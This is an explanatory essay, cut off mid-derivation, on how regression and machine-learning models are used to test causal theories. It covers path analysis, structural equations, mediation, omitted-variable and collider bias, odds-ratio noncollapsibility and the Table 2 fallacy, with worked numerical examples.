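# Linear Models, Machine Learning and the Testing of Causal Theories

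## What does it mean to test a causal theory with a statistical model?

A causal theory is a set of claims about how changing one thing would affect another. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a theory with one claim, while theories in psychology or economics often combine a dozen. To test a theory, a researcher collects data, fits a statistical model (an equation or procedure that relates an outcome to other variables) and checks whether the result agrees with what the theory implies. In the social sciences, the model is usually a regression or a closely related method. Machine-learning methods often predict better, but most researchers who test theories still use regression. Whether they have good reason to do so depends on what testing a theory involves.

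The data are either experimental or observational. In an experiment, the researcher decides who receives the supposed cause, ideally at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. Observational data record what people did by their own choice: survey answers, hospital files, sales. They are cheaper, and sometimes they are the only data available, since researchers may not force people to smoke. Their weakness is confounders, variables that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. Vowels (2022), in *A Causal Research Pipeline and Tutorial for Psychologists and Social Scientists*, gives the example of age in a comparison of surgery with medication. Younger patients may choose surgery more often and may also recover at a different rate, so a plain comparison of the two groups mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of age.

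Regression estimates the average of an outcome for given values of other variables. In its simplest form the equation is

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \epsilon$$

where $\beta_0$ is the average of $Y$ when $X$ is zero and $\epsilon$ is each individual's deviation from the average. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the difference in average $Y$ between individuals whose $X$ differs by one unit. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, illustrate this with ultrasound scans of 180 children in Melbourne who had urinary tract infections, some of which had spread to a kidney. The analysts regressed kidney length on age and on whether the kidney was infected. The coefficient for infection came out at 4.1, meaning that infected kidneys averaged 4.1 mm longer than uninfected ones at the same age.

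### Explaining, predicting, describing

The 4.1 mm is a difference between two groups of kidneys, and the arithmetic alone does not show that it is a causal effect. What a researcher may do with such a number depends on the purpose of the analysis. The best-known account of the possible purposes is *To Explain or to Predict?* by the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010), which distinguishes three kinds of modelling. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations. Predictive modelling uses a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations. Descriptive modelling summarises the data compactly, with little or no causal theory behind it.

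The same technique can serve all these purposes. The kidney regression is most easily read as description. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur also discuss a study of 282 cases of bowel obstruction in small children, in which clinicians used a regression for yes-or-no outcomes to predict whether a gas enema would clear the blockage. Someone else might fit the same kind of equation to test a theory about why enemas fail. Whether a study explains or predicts therefore depends on its goal, not on whether it uses regression or a neural network. In Shmueli's view, the goal affects every later step, from the choice of sample to the final report. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur want researchers to settle the type of question before they choose a model, and Shmueli strongly supports this position in a commentary, *To Explain, to Predict, or to Describe* (2025).

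### A worked case: trust in online shops

Shmueli's example of explanatory modelling comes from information systems, the field that studies how people and organisations use computing. In *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) wanted to know why customers return to an online shop. They began with the technology acceptance model (TAM), a theory already dominant in their field. In this theory, people adopt a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. They added that an online shop is also a seller, and that buyers tend to avoid sellers they do not trust.

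Trust, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use are constructs, which are abstract quantities in a theory that researchers represent with measured variables. Gefen and colleagues stated twelve directional hypotheses about their constructs. For instance, they hypothesized that trust in the seller raises the intention to use the site, and that familiarity with a trustworthy seller raises trust.

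They then turned to measurement. Nobody can observe trust directly, so they wrote questionnaire statements about the seller's integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They measured the intention to use the site with two statements, one about willingness to hand over credit card details and the other about willingness to give the seller the information it needs to provide good service. They gave the questionnaire to 400 students at an American business school and asked about the last website from which each had bought a book or CD. After they discarded students who had never made such a purchase, 213 responses remained. They chose books and CDs because buying them requires little trust, so an effect of trust here would suggest a larger one for goods such as used cars.

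The fitted model was a system of linear equations in which each hypothesis corresponded to one coefficient. The standardised coefficients for predicting intended use were 0.26 for trust and 0.40 for usefulness. Eleven of the twelve hypotheses passed. The exception was the hypothesised effect of familiarity on trust, whose coefficient of −0.01 was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gefen and colleagues used these numbers to draw conclusions about the constructs and then to advise sellers, for example to display guarantees and keep the site's layout conventional.

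Whether the data supported the hypothesis that familiarity raises trust depended on which other variables were in the model. The hypothesis failed in the larger model. Gefen and colleagues had dropped questionnaire statements that fitted poorly, so their familiarity measure covered visits to the site but no longer covered advertisements or press articles, and they suggest this as one possible reason for the missing effect. When they fitted a smaller model with only familiarity, trust and intended use, the coefficient from familiarity to trust rose to 0.49. They concluded that familiarity does increase trust, but through other constructs.

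The eleven successes do not prove causation. Every answer came from one questionnaire at one moment, and a student who has already settled on a shop may well talk themselves into trusting it. Gefen and colleagues concede that causality "can only be inferred through the theory". Shmueli conjectures that social scientists normally work this way, fitting models of association to observational data and relying on theory for the causal interpretation. Shmueli and Koppius (2011), in *Predictive Analytics in Information Systems Research*, add that many statisticians frown on the practice. It seems somewhat circular to use a theory to interpret a number causally and then cite that number as support for the theory. Still, the theory could have failed the test. A coefficient near zero for trust would have forced Gefen and colleagues to repair or abandon a central claim, as they had to reconsider familiarity.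 Passing the test therefore gives the theory some support, but much less than proof that trust brings customers back.

### Matching the model to the theory

Shmueli has a notation for the gap between theory and data. Suppose that according to a theory one construct, $\mathcal{X}$, causes another, $\mathcal{Y}$, through some function $F$:

$$\mathcal{Y} = F(\mathcal{X})$$

$F$ may be a formula, but it may equally be a diagram of arrows or a few sentences. On the side of the data there are measured variables $X$ and $Y$ and a statistical function $f$, for example

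$$E(Y) = f(X)$$

where $E(Y)$ is the average of $Y$. In the shopping study $F$ is the diagram of twelve hypothesised arrows, $X$ and $Y$ are questionnaire answers, and $f$ is the system of linear equations.

$F$ rarely determines $f$. "Trust raises intended use" is consistent with a straight line, a curve that flattens out, or a sudden jump at some threshold. Shmueli notes that researchers therefore often consider several candidate functions and choose among them based partly on the study's design and partly on the standards of their discipline. The straight line often comes from the researcher's habits rather than from the theory.

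Testing nonetheless requires $f$ to match $F$ as closely as possible. The immediate result of a test is a fact about $f$, such as that a certain coefficient is positive, but the researcher wants a conclusion about $F$. The result supports such a conclusion only if the tested part of $f$ corresponds to the relevant part of $F$. If Gefen and colleagues had merged all their questions into a single score of general satisfaction, the score might have correlated closely with intended use, but no number in the model would have been relevant to the claim about trust.

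Prediction involves only $X$, $Y$ and $f$, not $F$. Shmueli and Koppius recast the shopping study as a prediction task. Suppose a shop gives new customers the same questionnaire without the questions about intention, and wants to predict the missing answers. The analyst would choose questions by how closely their answers track intention, whatever construct they belong to, then try many kinds of model and keep the one that predicted best for people left out of the fitting. With a larger sample, the analyst could set some respondents aside for this check, but with 213, Shmueli and Koppius recommend cross-validation, in which the analyst repeatedly fits the model to most of the data and tests it on the few cases left out. Shmueli adds that even if the theory is true, a function other than the one it implies may predict better.

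### Which models researchers consider suitable

Shmueli argues that because $f$ must match $F$, explanatory modelling requires interpretable models that a researcher can easily link to the theory. On this account, that is why regression is popular and why neural networks, nearest neighbours and "uninterpretable nonparametric models" are considered ill-suited to explanatory modelling.

A parametric model is one whose form the analyst fixes in advance, up to a small, fixed set of numbers. The kidney regression has five: a baseline, the coefficient for infection and three coefficients for a curve in age. Its form also has consequences. The fitted curves for infected and uninfected kidneys run exactly parallel, and Carlin and Moreno-Betancur point out that they do so only because the equation assumes it, although the original figure caption presented this as if it were a finding. A nonparametric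 model has no form fixed in advance and can grow more complex as data accumulate. Three examples recur in debates about theory testing, and "flexible learners" is a convenient name for them:

- **Nearest neighbours.** To predict an outcome for a new person, the method finds the people in the data whose measurements are most similar and averages their outcomes. There is no equation at all; the stored data do the work.
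- **Random forests.** The algorithm builds hundreds of decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits ("is the trust rating above 4?"), using a random resample of the data for each tree and a random selection of variables at each split. The prediction is the average or the majority vote of the trees.
- **Neural networks.** The inputs pass through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A training algorithm adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the outputs come close to the outcomes in the data.

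A neural network of a given size has finitely many weights, so it is technically parametric. Shmueli and Koppius nevertheless list neural networks among nonparametric methods, and in practice the label fits. Analysts choose the number of weights by trial rather than from a theory, and they use larger networks when they have more data. A large enough network can approximate almost any continuous relationship.

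Shmueli is partly reporting what researchers think, but she also agrees that algorithmic methods suit prediction and description rather than explanation. She bases this view on the argument about $F$ and $f$, not on any trial in which researchers tested theories with flexible learners and went wrong. Vowels also wants to test causal theories, but recommends replacing linear models with flexible learners, arguing that the linear form is probably false.

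Shmueli cites a count she made with Koppius as evidence of how one-sided practice had become. Using a keyword search and a manual check, they found 52 empirical papers that had a predictive goal or claimed predictive power among the 1,072 papers that the two leading information-systems journals published between 1990 and 2006. Seven of the 52 carried out proper predictive modelling or testing, which mainly requires measuring accuracy on data not used to fit the model. The other 45 inferred predictive power from how well the model fitted the data at hand. The figure of 52 in 1,072 somewhat exaggerates the rarity of prediction, because the total includes qualitative and purely theoretical papers, and the count covers a single field up to 2006. The figure of seven in 52 is stronger evidence, because it shows that even researchers who discussed prediction mostly did not test it properly.

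### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments over linear models and machine learning often confuse whether the data support a causal claim with whether the model's form lets a researcher state and test that claim.

The first question, identification, is about which assumptions would let a researcher compute a causal effect from the distribution of the observed data. In the comparison of surgery and medication, suppose that age is the only confounder. An analyst can compare patients of the same age if the hospital recorded it, but otherwise neither more patients nor a better model will help. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that when a supposed cause is confounded, its regression coefficient need not correspond to a causal effect. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect either. For instance, punctual deliveries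 might lead students both to trust a shop and to get into the habit of using it. Trust would then have a positive coefficient in a regression and be a useful predictor in a random forest, even if trust itself had no effect.

The second question remains even when the first has a good answer. Suppose a shop shows a guarantee seal to a random half of its visitors. Because chance decides who sees it, comparing average purchases between the two halves estimates the seal's effect. But the theory may be that the seal works twice as well on first-time visitors as on returning ones. To test that, the researcher needs a quantity that measures how the effect differs between the two kinds of visitor. A regression can have a coefficient for this difference. A neural network trained on the same data may predict purchases more accurately but have no single weight that corresponds to it, so the researcher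 would have to calculate the difference from the network's predictions.

Vowels distinguishes errors of causal structure from errors of functional form, and observes that when the causal structure is wrong, the estimates mean little whatever functional form is used.

*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) argues against the division between prediction and causal inference. On this view, an analyst who estimates a causal effect is also predicting an outcome, the one under a treatment that the person did not receive. Fernández-Loría still requires assumptions that justify the step from observed outcomes to unobserved ones, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. But once those assumptions hold, the view leaves no reason in principle to keep flexible learners out of causal work. Shmueli's objection to neural networks is about form, while the more common complaint, that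 machine learning finds only correlations, is about identification. That complaint applies just as much to the linear equations that Gefen and colleagues fitted to their 213 questionnaires.

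## How does a causal hypothesis become a coefficient?

A regression equation has causal meaning only when a researcher gives it one. The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed a way to do this between 1918 and 1921, and guinea pigs were among the first things he applied it to.

### From guinea pigs to economic policy

Wright wanted to know how much heredity and environment each contributed to the coat patterns of guinea pigs. The correlation between littermates could not settle the matter, because littermates share both parents and an environment. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, describes the solution. Wright drew a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. He gave each arrow a number, the path coefficient, which measures how much that cause contributes to variation in the effect. He also assumed that all effects were linear and additive. The correlation between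 two variables is then a sum over the routes that connect them, and each route contributes the product of the coefficients along it. For two littermates (with the letters changed from Wright's) this gives

$$r = 2h^2g^2p^2 + s^2$$

where $h$ belongs to the arrow from an animal's genes to its coat, $g$ to the arrow from germ cell to offspring, $p$ to the arrow from parent to germ cell, and $s$ to the arrow from the environment the litter shares. The 2 is there because there are two parents. Mendel's laws supplied $g$ and $p$, the animals supplied $r$, and further equations of this kind let Wright solve for the rest. In a randomly mated stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern and irregular development for 57.5%, which left very little for the shared environment.

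These percentages depend on the diagram, and different arrows could have produced different percentages from the same correlations. In 1922 a critic, Henry Niles, accused Wright of confusing correlation with causation. Wright replied that he had "never made the preposterous claim" that path coefficients could reveal causal relations by themselves. Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, retell this exchange and complain that critics were still making Niles's mistake ninety years later. In their account, the researcher supplies the causal assumptions, and the data then determine the sizes of the effects and sometimes contradict the assumptions.

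The economist Trygve Haavelmo argued in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) that a system of equations becomes economics only if the economist, besides calling $x$ "consumption" and $y$ "price", has in mind an experiment, at least an imaginable one, that would measure these quantities. A structural equation is an equation of this kind. It describes how the variable on the left would respond if someone set the variables on the right to chosen values.

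Such an equation can differ sharply from a regression, and Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits a 1943 paper of Haavelmo's with showing this. The difference is easiest to see when two variables affect each other. Suppose that growers deliver a larger quantity $Q$ of a crop when its price $P$ is high, and that the price falls when they deliver more:

$$Q = 0.5P + v, \qquad P = -Q + w$$

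Here $v$ and $w$ stand for everything else, such as the weather and consumers' incomes. Solving the two equations gives $P = (w - v)/1.5$ and $Q = (v + 0.5w)/1.5$. If $v$ and $w$ are independent and have equal variance, a regression of $Q$ on $P$ has a slope of −0.25. Anyone who read that slope causally would conclude that growers produce less when prices rise. But if a government fixed the price, it would in effect delete the second equation and keep the first, and each extra unit of price would increase the crop by half a unit. Pearl writes $E(Q \mid do(P=p))$ for the average quantity when someone sets the price to $p$, and $E(Q \mid P=p)$ for the average quantity when the price happens to be $p$.

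Structural equations and regressions are easy to confuse because they look identical on paper, but Bollen and Pearl point out that their error terms differ. In a regression, the error is whatever the fitted line leaves over, so it is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables by construction. In a structural equation, it stands for the omitted causes of the outcome, and the researcher has to judge whether those causes are correlated with the explanatory variables. Chen and Pearl (2013), in *Regression and Causation*, examined six popular econometrics textbooks. All six call the structural equation a "regression" equation, and none has separate notation for the average outcome when an explanatory variable is observed at some value and the average when it is set to that value.

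### Translating hypotheses

An invented study of job training shows how the translation works. An employment office puts a random half of its applicants through a course ($T=1$ for them, $T=0$ for the others). It later measures everyone's skill $M$ with a test, in points, and records their hourly wage $Y$ in dollars. The theory is that training raises skill and that skill raises wages. As structural equations, with the constants left out:

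$$M = aT + u$$

$$Y = bM + cT + e$$

The coefficient $c$ represents any effect of training on wages that doesn't operate through skill, for instance because employers like the certificate. Suppose the estimates are $a = 2$ (standard error 0.25), $b = 1.5$ (0.3) and $c = 0.5$ (0.2). A standard error is roughly how much an estimate typically differs from the true value because of random sampling. If a coefficient were zero, an estimate more than about two standard errors from zero would occur less than one time in twenty, so by convention researchers who get such an estimate reject the hypothesis that the coefficient is zero.

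| Hypothesis | Restriction on the coefficients |
|---|---|
| Training raises skill | $a > 0$ |
| Training affects wages only through skill | $c = 0$ |
| Training raises wages by way of skill | $ab > 0$ |
| Training does less for people with work experience | $d < 0$, where $d$ multiplies training × experience |
| Classroom and workshop training work equally well | $a_1 = a_2$ |

The estimate of $a$ is eight standard errors above zero, which clearly supports the claim that training raises skill. If training works only through skill, $c$ should be zero. The $t$ statistic for $c$, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is 2.5, so a researcher would reject $c = 0$ even though the direct effect is only 50 cents an hour.

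Bollen and Pearl call an assumption strong when it gives a parameter a specific value, such as zero, and weak when it only rules some values out, so $c = 0$ is a strong assumption and $a > 0$ a weak one. A test depends mostly on the strong assumptions. Three variables have six variances and covariances. If $u$ and $e$ are uncorrelated, the training model has six free quantities to match them: $a$, $b$, $c$ and the variances of $T$, $u$ and $e$. It therefore fits any such data perfectly. The model as a whole can fail only after the researcher sets $c$ to zero. Bollen and Pearl suspect that researchers contributed to the misunderstanding of the method by defending their nonzero coefficients and passing over their zeros.

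Mediation, the claim that one variable affects another by way of a third, takes a little algebra. Substituting the skill equation into the wage equation gives

$$Y = (ab + c)T + (bu + e)$$

Training therefore raises wages by $ab$ = 3 dollars through skill and by 50 cents directly, for a total effect of 3.50. The product follows Wright's rule of multiplying along a route. It needs a standard error of its own, which the delta method approximates from how much the product changes when either factor changes slightly:

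$$SE(ab) \approx \sqrt{b^2\,SE(a)^2 + a^2\,SE(b)^2} = \sqrt{1.5^2 \cdot 0.25^2 + 2^2 \cdot 0.3^2} \approx 0.71$$

The indirect effect is more than four standard errors from zero. (The formula treats the sampling errors of $a$ and $b$ as uncorrelated, which is reasonable in this model.)

Moderation means that the size of an effect depends on another variable. Let $W = 1$ for applicants with work experience. The researcher adds $W$ and the product $T \times W$ to the skill equation:

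$$M = a_0T + kW + d(T \times W) + u$$

Training now raises skill by $a_0$ for people without experience and by $a_0 + d$ for people with it. Suppose half the applicants have experience, and the course adds 2.6 points for the inexperienced and 1.4 for the experienced. Then $d = -1.2$. Because each effect is estimated from half the sample, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.5, twice that of the average effect, and $d$ narrowly passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Daoud (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Effects*, calls this approach deductive because the researcher has to name the moderating variable beforehand. It keeps the result close to the theory, but the researcher will miss any pattern nobody thought to specify.

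The last row of the table requires a study with three equal groups that receive no training, classroom training or workshop training. Suppose the estimated effects on skill are 2.3 points for classroom training and 1.7 points for workshop training, each with a standard error of 0.35. The restriction $a_1 = a_2$ means that the difference between these effects is zero. The estimated difference is 0.6, and its standard error is also 0.35 because the comparison does not involve the untrained group. The data do not reject equality, but they are also compatible with a classroom advantage of more than a point.

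### What the division into 3 and 0.5 assumes

The course was assigned at random, so $T$ has no confounders with $M$ or $Y$, and the total effect of 3.50 dollars needs little further defence. But skill was not randomised, so the division of that effect into parts of 3.00 and 0.50 is causal only if $M$ and $Y$ have no confounders other than $T$. This condition also rules out confounders that the course itself affects, such as confidence.

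In the equations, this means that $u$ and $e$ must be uncorrelated. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) discusses a similar pair of equations. When their errors are correlated, the structural coefficient keeps its causal meaning, but an ordinary regression no longer estimates it. Suppose motivation raises both test scores and wages. Some of motivation's effect on wages is then attributed to skill, so $b$ comes out too high and $c$ too low, while $ab + c$ stays at 3.50. A confounder that raised skill and lowered wages would do the reverse, and could produce an estimated direct effect of 50 cents when the true direct effect is zero. The rejection of "only through skill" therefore depends on the assumption that $u$ and $e$ are uncorrelated, which randomly assigning training does not guarantee.

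### A coefficient as a slope between residuals

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem makes it easier to see which comparisons lie behind each coefficient. To find the coefficient of one variable in a regression with several, regress that variable on all the others and keep the residuals, which are the part the others fail to predict. The slope of $Y$ on those residuals equals the coefficient exactly. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, one may replace $Y$ by its own residuals as well, but only the step for the explanatory variable is essential. Four imaginary applicants are enough for an illustration:

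| Applicant | Training $T$ | Skill $M$ | Wage $Y$ | Residual of $M$ given $T$ | Residual of $T$ given $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 10.00 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 6 | 13.00 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Carla | 1 | 6 | 13.50 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Dev | 1 | 8 | 16.50 | +1 | 0 |

The slope of wages on the skill residuals is 1.5, the value of $b$. It comes from comparing Ben with Ana and Dev with Carla. In each pair, the person with two more points of skill earns three dollars more. These comparisons are within the trained and untrained groups, and random assignment does not make people within a group alike.

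The slope of wages on the training residuals is 0.5, the value of $c$. Ana and Dev have residuals of zero and contribute nothing to the slope, so $c$ is the 50-cent wage difference between Ben and Carla, who have the same skill. But Carla reached 6 points with the course and Ben without it, so they may well differ in other ways that affect wages, which is the confounding problem.

*The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that the result is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about probability, and traces it back to Yule in 1907. It therefore holds for any table of numbers, however confounded. This is a reason for care with the usual phrase that a coefficient is the effect of one variable with the others "held constant". A correspondent quoted in *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's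 blog, complains that textbooks shortchange students by teaching it. Nobody held Ben's and Carla's skill constant; they happened to get the same score. *Causal Analysis After Haavelmo* presents holding inputs fixed as a hypothetical operation inside a causal model, whereas the regression only supplies slopes on residuals. The two coincide when the causal assumptions are right. (Some methods that bring machine learning into causal work also start from residuals.)

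### What the linear form asserts

A researcher who writes $Y = bM + cT + e$ as a structural equation assumes more than the verbal theory states. Bollen and Pearl list three assumptions in an equation of this type. Linearity means that going from 4 to 5 points of skill adds the same 1.50 as going from 14 to 15. In the wage equation the effects are also additive, so the course adds 50 cents at every level of skill. Exclusion means that with $M$ and $T$ fixed, changes in other variables in the model do not affect wages. Homogeneity means that the effects are the same for everyone. An experimenter who could set skill and training at will could refute linearity and exclusion. Comparisons of group averages cannot fully test homogeneity, because it is a claim about individuals.

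These assumptions are restrictive, which is partly an advantage for testing. Haavelmo defines a theoretical model as a restriction on how variables can vary together. Observations count against the model when it makes them impossible or almost impossible. Under the wage equation, average wages must lie on two parallel lines, one for the trained and one for the untrained. If $c = 0$, the lines merge into one, and a gap between the groups' average wages at any level of skill is evidence against the theory. If the researcher allowed each group its own arbitrary curve, the model would allow many more patterns, and it would take more data to contradict any of them.

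The disadvantage is that a rejection may occur because the equation is wrong, not the theory. If wages rise with skill along a curve, a linear equation can give a nonzero $c$ even though training has no direct effect on wages. The measurements can also cause a false rejection. Haavelmo compares this to checking the law of falling bodies in a vacuum by dropping stones through air. If the course teaches punctuality and the skill test covers only typing, $c$ will include the effect of punctuality on wages, and the researcher may reject a theory that was true of skill in the intended sense.

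### Odds ratios

The translation becomes less tidy when the outcome is yes or no, for instance whether an applicant has found a job. Researchers then usually fit a logistic regression, like the clinicians in the bowel-obstruction study. It is linear in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability $p$ of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta T + \gamma X$$

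The quantity $e^{\beta}$ is the odds ratio, the factor by which the treatment multiplies the odds among people with the same $X$. Unlike a difference in averages, it can change when the researcher adds a covariate, even if there is no confounding at all. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates this with a small notional trial:

| | Deaths, intervention | Deaths, control | Odds ratio | Difference in risk |
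|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum A | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Stratum B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The two arms contain the same mix of strata, so the stratum is not a confounder. The odds ratio is 9 in each stratum but 5.4 overall. Pooling averages the risks of 0.9 and 0.5 in one arm to 0.7, and the risks of 0.5 and 0.1 in the other to 0.3. Odds are a nonlinear function of risk, so the odds ratio of the averaged risks need not equal the odds ratio that both strata share. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. The gap can be smaller. An example in *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) has an odds ratio of 5 within groups and 4.1 overall. Risk differences and risk ratios do not behave this way. For both measures, Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016), in *On the collapsibility of measures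 of effect in the counterfactual causal framework*, give weights that make the average of the subgroup causal effects equal the overall effect. They also show that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

Many students learn to detect confounding by adding a covariate and seeing whether the estimate changes. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) warns that an odds ratio can change even without confounding, because it is noncollapsible. The paper adds that noncollapsibility alone moves the overall odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, and that the shift is large only when the effect is strong and the strata differ greatly in risk.

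*Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes that if the treatment has no effect, the odds ratio is 1 both within groups and overall. The hypothesis of zero effect is therefore the same with or without covariate adjustment. Adding a covariate can make the test of this hypothesis more powerful while making the estimated coefficient less precise. This puzzled researchers who expected power and precision to increase together, as they do in linear regression, and it discouraged some of them from adjusting for covariates.

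The problem is worse for mediation analysis. In the linear training model, adding skill to a regression of wages on training lowers the coefficient of training from 3.5 to 0.5, and the drop of 3 equals the indirect effect, $ab$. In a logistic regression, noncollapsibility would also change the coefficient of training, so the size of the change would no longer measure the indirect effect.

Moderation presents a different difficulty. Daoud notes that interaction coefficients on the log-odds scale are harder to interpret. In the notional trial, the odds ratio and the risk difference are each the same in both strata, so a researcher using either measure would report no moderation. But the intervention multiplies the risk of death by 1.8 in stratum A and by 5 in stratum B. Whether a theory that the effect is equal in both strata passes the test therefore depends on the scale, which the words "equal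 effect" don't specify.

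## When does a coefficient fail to measure the effect the theory predicts?

In the training study, chance decided which applicants took the course. If applicants signed up themselves instead, the employment office could fit the same equation, but the coefficient on training might no longer be the effect of training on wages. The best-known reason is confounding. Adding the wrong variables to the equation can also cause this problem, and even without confounding, the coefficient may be an average that doesn't answer anyone's question.

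### Leaving a variable out

Suppose that wages follow the structural equation

$$Y = \beta T + \gamma U + e$$

where $U$ is motivation, which the office did not measure, and $e$ is uncorrelated with both $T$ and $U$. The office regresses wages on training alone. The slope of such a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of $T$, and substituting the equation for $Y$ gives

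$$\frac{Cov(T,Y)}{Var(T)} = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{Cov(T,U)}{Var(T)} = \beta + \gamma\delta$$

The term $\gamma\delta$ is the omitted-variable bias, where $\delta$ is the slope from a regression of motivation on training. This slope is the difference in average motivation between people who took the course and people who did not. Random assignment makes $\delta$ zero on average, whatever the size of $\gamma$.

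Suppose the true effect is again 3.50 dollars an hour and each point on a motivation scale adds 2 dollars. If the volunteers are on average one point more motivated than the rest, the coefficient is 3.50 + 2 × 1 = 5.50. If the office instead steers its least motivated applicants into the course, and they are on average two points below the others, the coefficient is 3.50 − 2 × 2 = −0.50, so a useful course looks slightly harmful.

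When the regression includes other controls, the formula still holds, but $\delta$ is now the coefficient of training in a regression of motivation on training and those controls. Adding controls doesn't always reduce the bias. Suppose the volunteers are more motivated, which raises the coefficient by 2 dollars, but also less experienced, which lowers it by 2 dollars. The two biases cancel, so the plain comparison gives the correct estimate of 3.50. Controlling for experience alone removes only the downward bias and moves the estimate to 5.50.

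A larger sample would only estimate 5.50 more precisely. Vowels (2020) warns in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science* that when a model is misspecified, replications and larger samples may only reinforce a flawed conclusion.

The coefficient on an interaction term can also fail to measure the moderation a theory predicts. Suppose a researcher tests whether training helps experienced applicants less by adding the product of training and experience to the equation. Experienced applicants also tend to be older. If training helps older people less and the equation omits the product of training and age, the coefficient on training times experience will also reflect the difference by age. Feigenberg, Ost and Qureshi point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Interacted Models* that in such cases the researcher already has the missing variable and has just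 left it out. They replicated 205 estimates from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found that the omission mattered.

### Adding a variable that does harm

Controlling for every available variable can remove part of the effect being measured. Adding skill, a mediator, to the wage regression leaves only the course's direct effect of 50 cents. An office that controlled for skill because it is obviously relevant to wages would conclude that the course barely raises them.

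A harder mistake to spot is controlling for a common effect of the treatment and something else. Suppose half the applicants have family connections, which add 4 dollars to the hourly wage and are unrelated to who takes the course. Large firms hire everyone who has training or connections, and everyone else ends up at a small firm. Firm size has no effect on pay. If the researcher controls for it, the coefficient compares only employees of large firms, since nobody at a small firm has training. All the untrained employees of large firms have connections, but only half the trained ones do. The trained therefore earn an average of 5.50 dollars above the baseline, 3.50 from the course and 2 from connections, while the untrained earn 4 dollars above it. The coefficient is 1.50, even though the course was assigned at random and a comparison without the control would have given the correct 3.50.

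A researcher may not be able to tell from the correlations whether firm size is a confounder, a mediator or a common effect. The researcher has to decide this from knowledge of how people get jobs, so even the choice of controls depends on a causal theory.

### Coefficients of the control variables

Medical papers usually describe the participants in their first table and give the regression results in the second, with a row for the supposed cause and often a row for each control. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) explain why it is a mistake to interpret all the rows the same way. In their example, researchers want to know whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. Age affects smoking, and both affect infection and stroke, so the researchers control for both in a logistic regression. If there are no other confounders, the HIV coefficient represents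 the total effect of infection on the log odds of a stroke.

The smoking coefficient covers only the part of smoking's effect on stroke that bypasses HIV, because in this example smoking affects stroke partly through HIV, and the regression holds HIV fixed. Likewise, the age coefficient leaves out any effect that works through smoking or HIV. A reader who compares the three coefficients to see which factor matters most is therefore comparing HIV's total effect with partial effects of smoking and age.

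Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured variable, such as a stressful job, that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress is related to HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But the smoking coefficient now mixes the effects of smoking and stress. The age coefficient is also wrong, because smoking is a common effect of age and stress, like firm size in the wage example. Interactions are affected too. HIV may be more dangerous among smokers than among non-smokers, but if stress is the reason, persuading people to quit will not make HIV less dangerous to them.

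*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the problem to applying the same set of adjustments to every variable in a model. Estimating the effect of a different exposure therefore generally requires a different model, as *Reflection on modern methods* notes. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and considers the coefficients of controls not worth reporting. That seems too strict. Westreich and Greenland mention that researchers with no data on smoking may want to know its direct effect on stroke, to judge how much omitting smoking could have biased their own results. They would use that effect as the $\gamma$ in the omitted-variable formula.

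The fallacy makes it harder to test theories with many hypotheses. Gefen and colleagues read twelve coefficients from one system of equations, and each needs its own argument about confounders and its own choice between a total and a direct effect. If their diagram is right, their two estimates for familiarity and trust are a total effect (0.49) and a direct effect (−0.01), so they don't contradict each other.

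Westreich and Greenland also suspect that researchers avoid better models because they want a tidy table. Flexible curves and machine learning can fit the data better, but they don't produce simple coefficients to list in a table.

### A weighted average nobody chose

Suppose now that confounding is no problem at all. The office runs its course in two towns with equal numbers of applicants, and within each town a lottery decides who attends. The towns differ in how many places they have and in how much the course raises test scores:

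| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants trained, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Effect on test score | 0 | 10 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The average effect over all applicants is 5 points. A researcher regresses scores on training and town, which is the textbook way to allow for the different shares. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of training is the slope of scores on the residuals of training given town. In each town the residual is $1-p$ for a trained applicant and $-p$ for an untrained one, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Working out the slope gives

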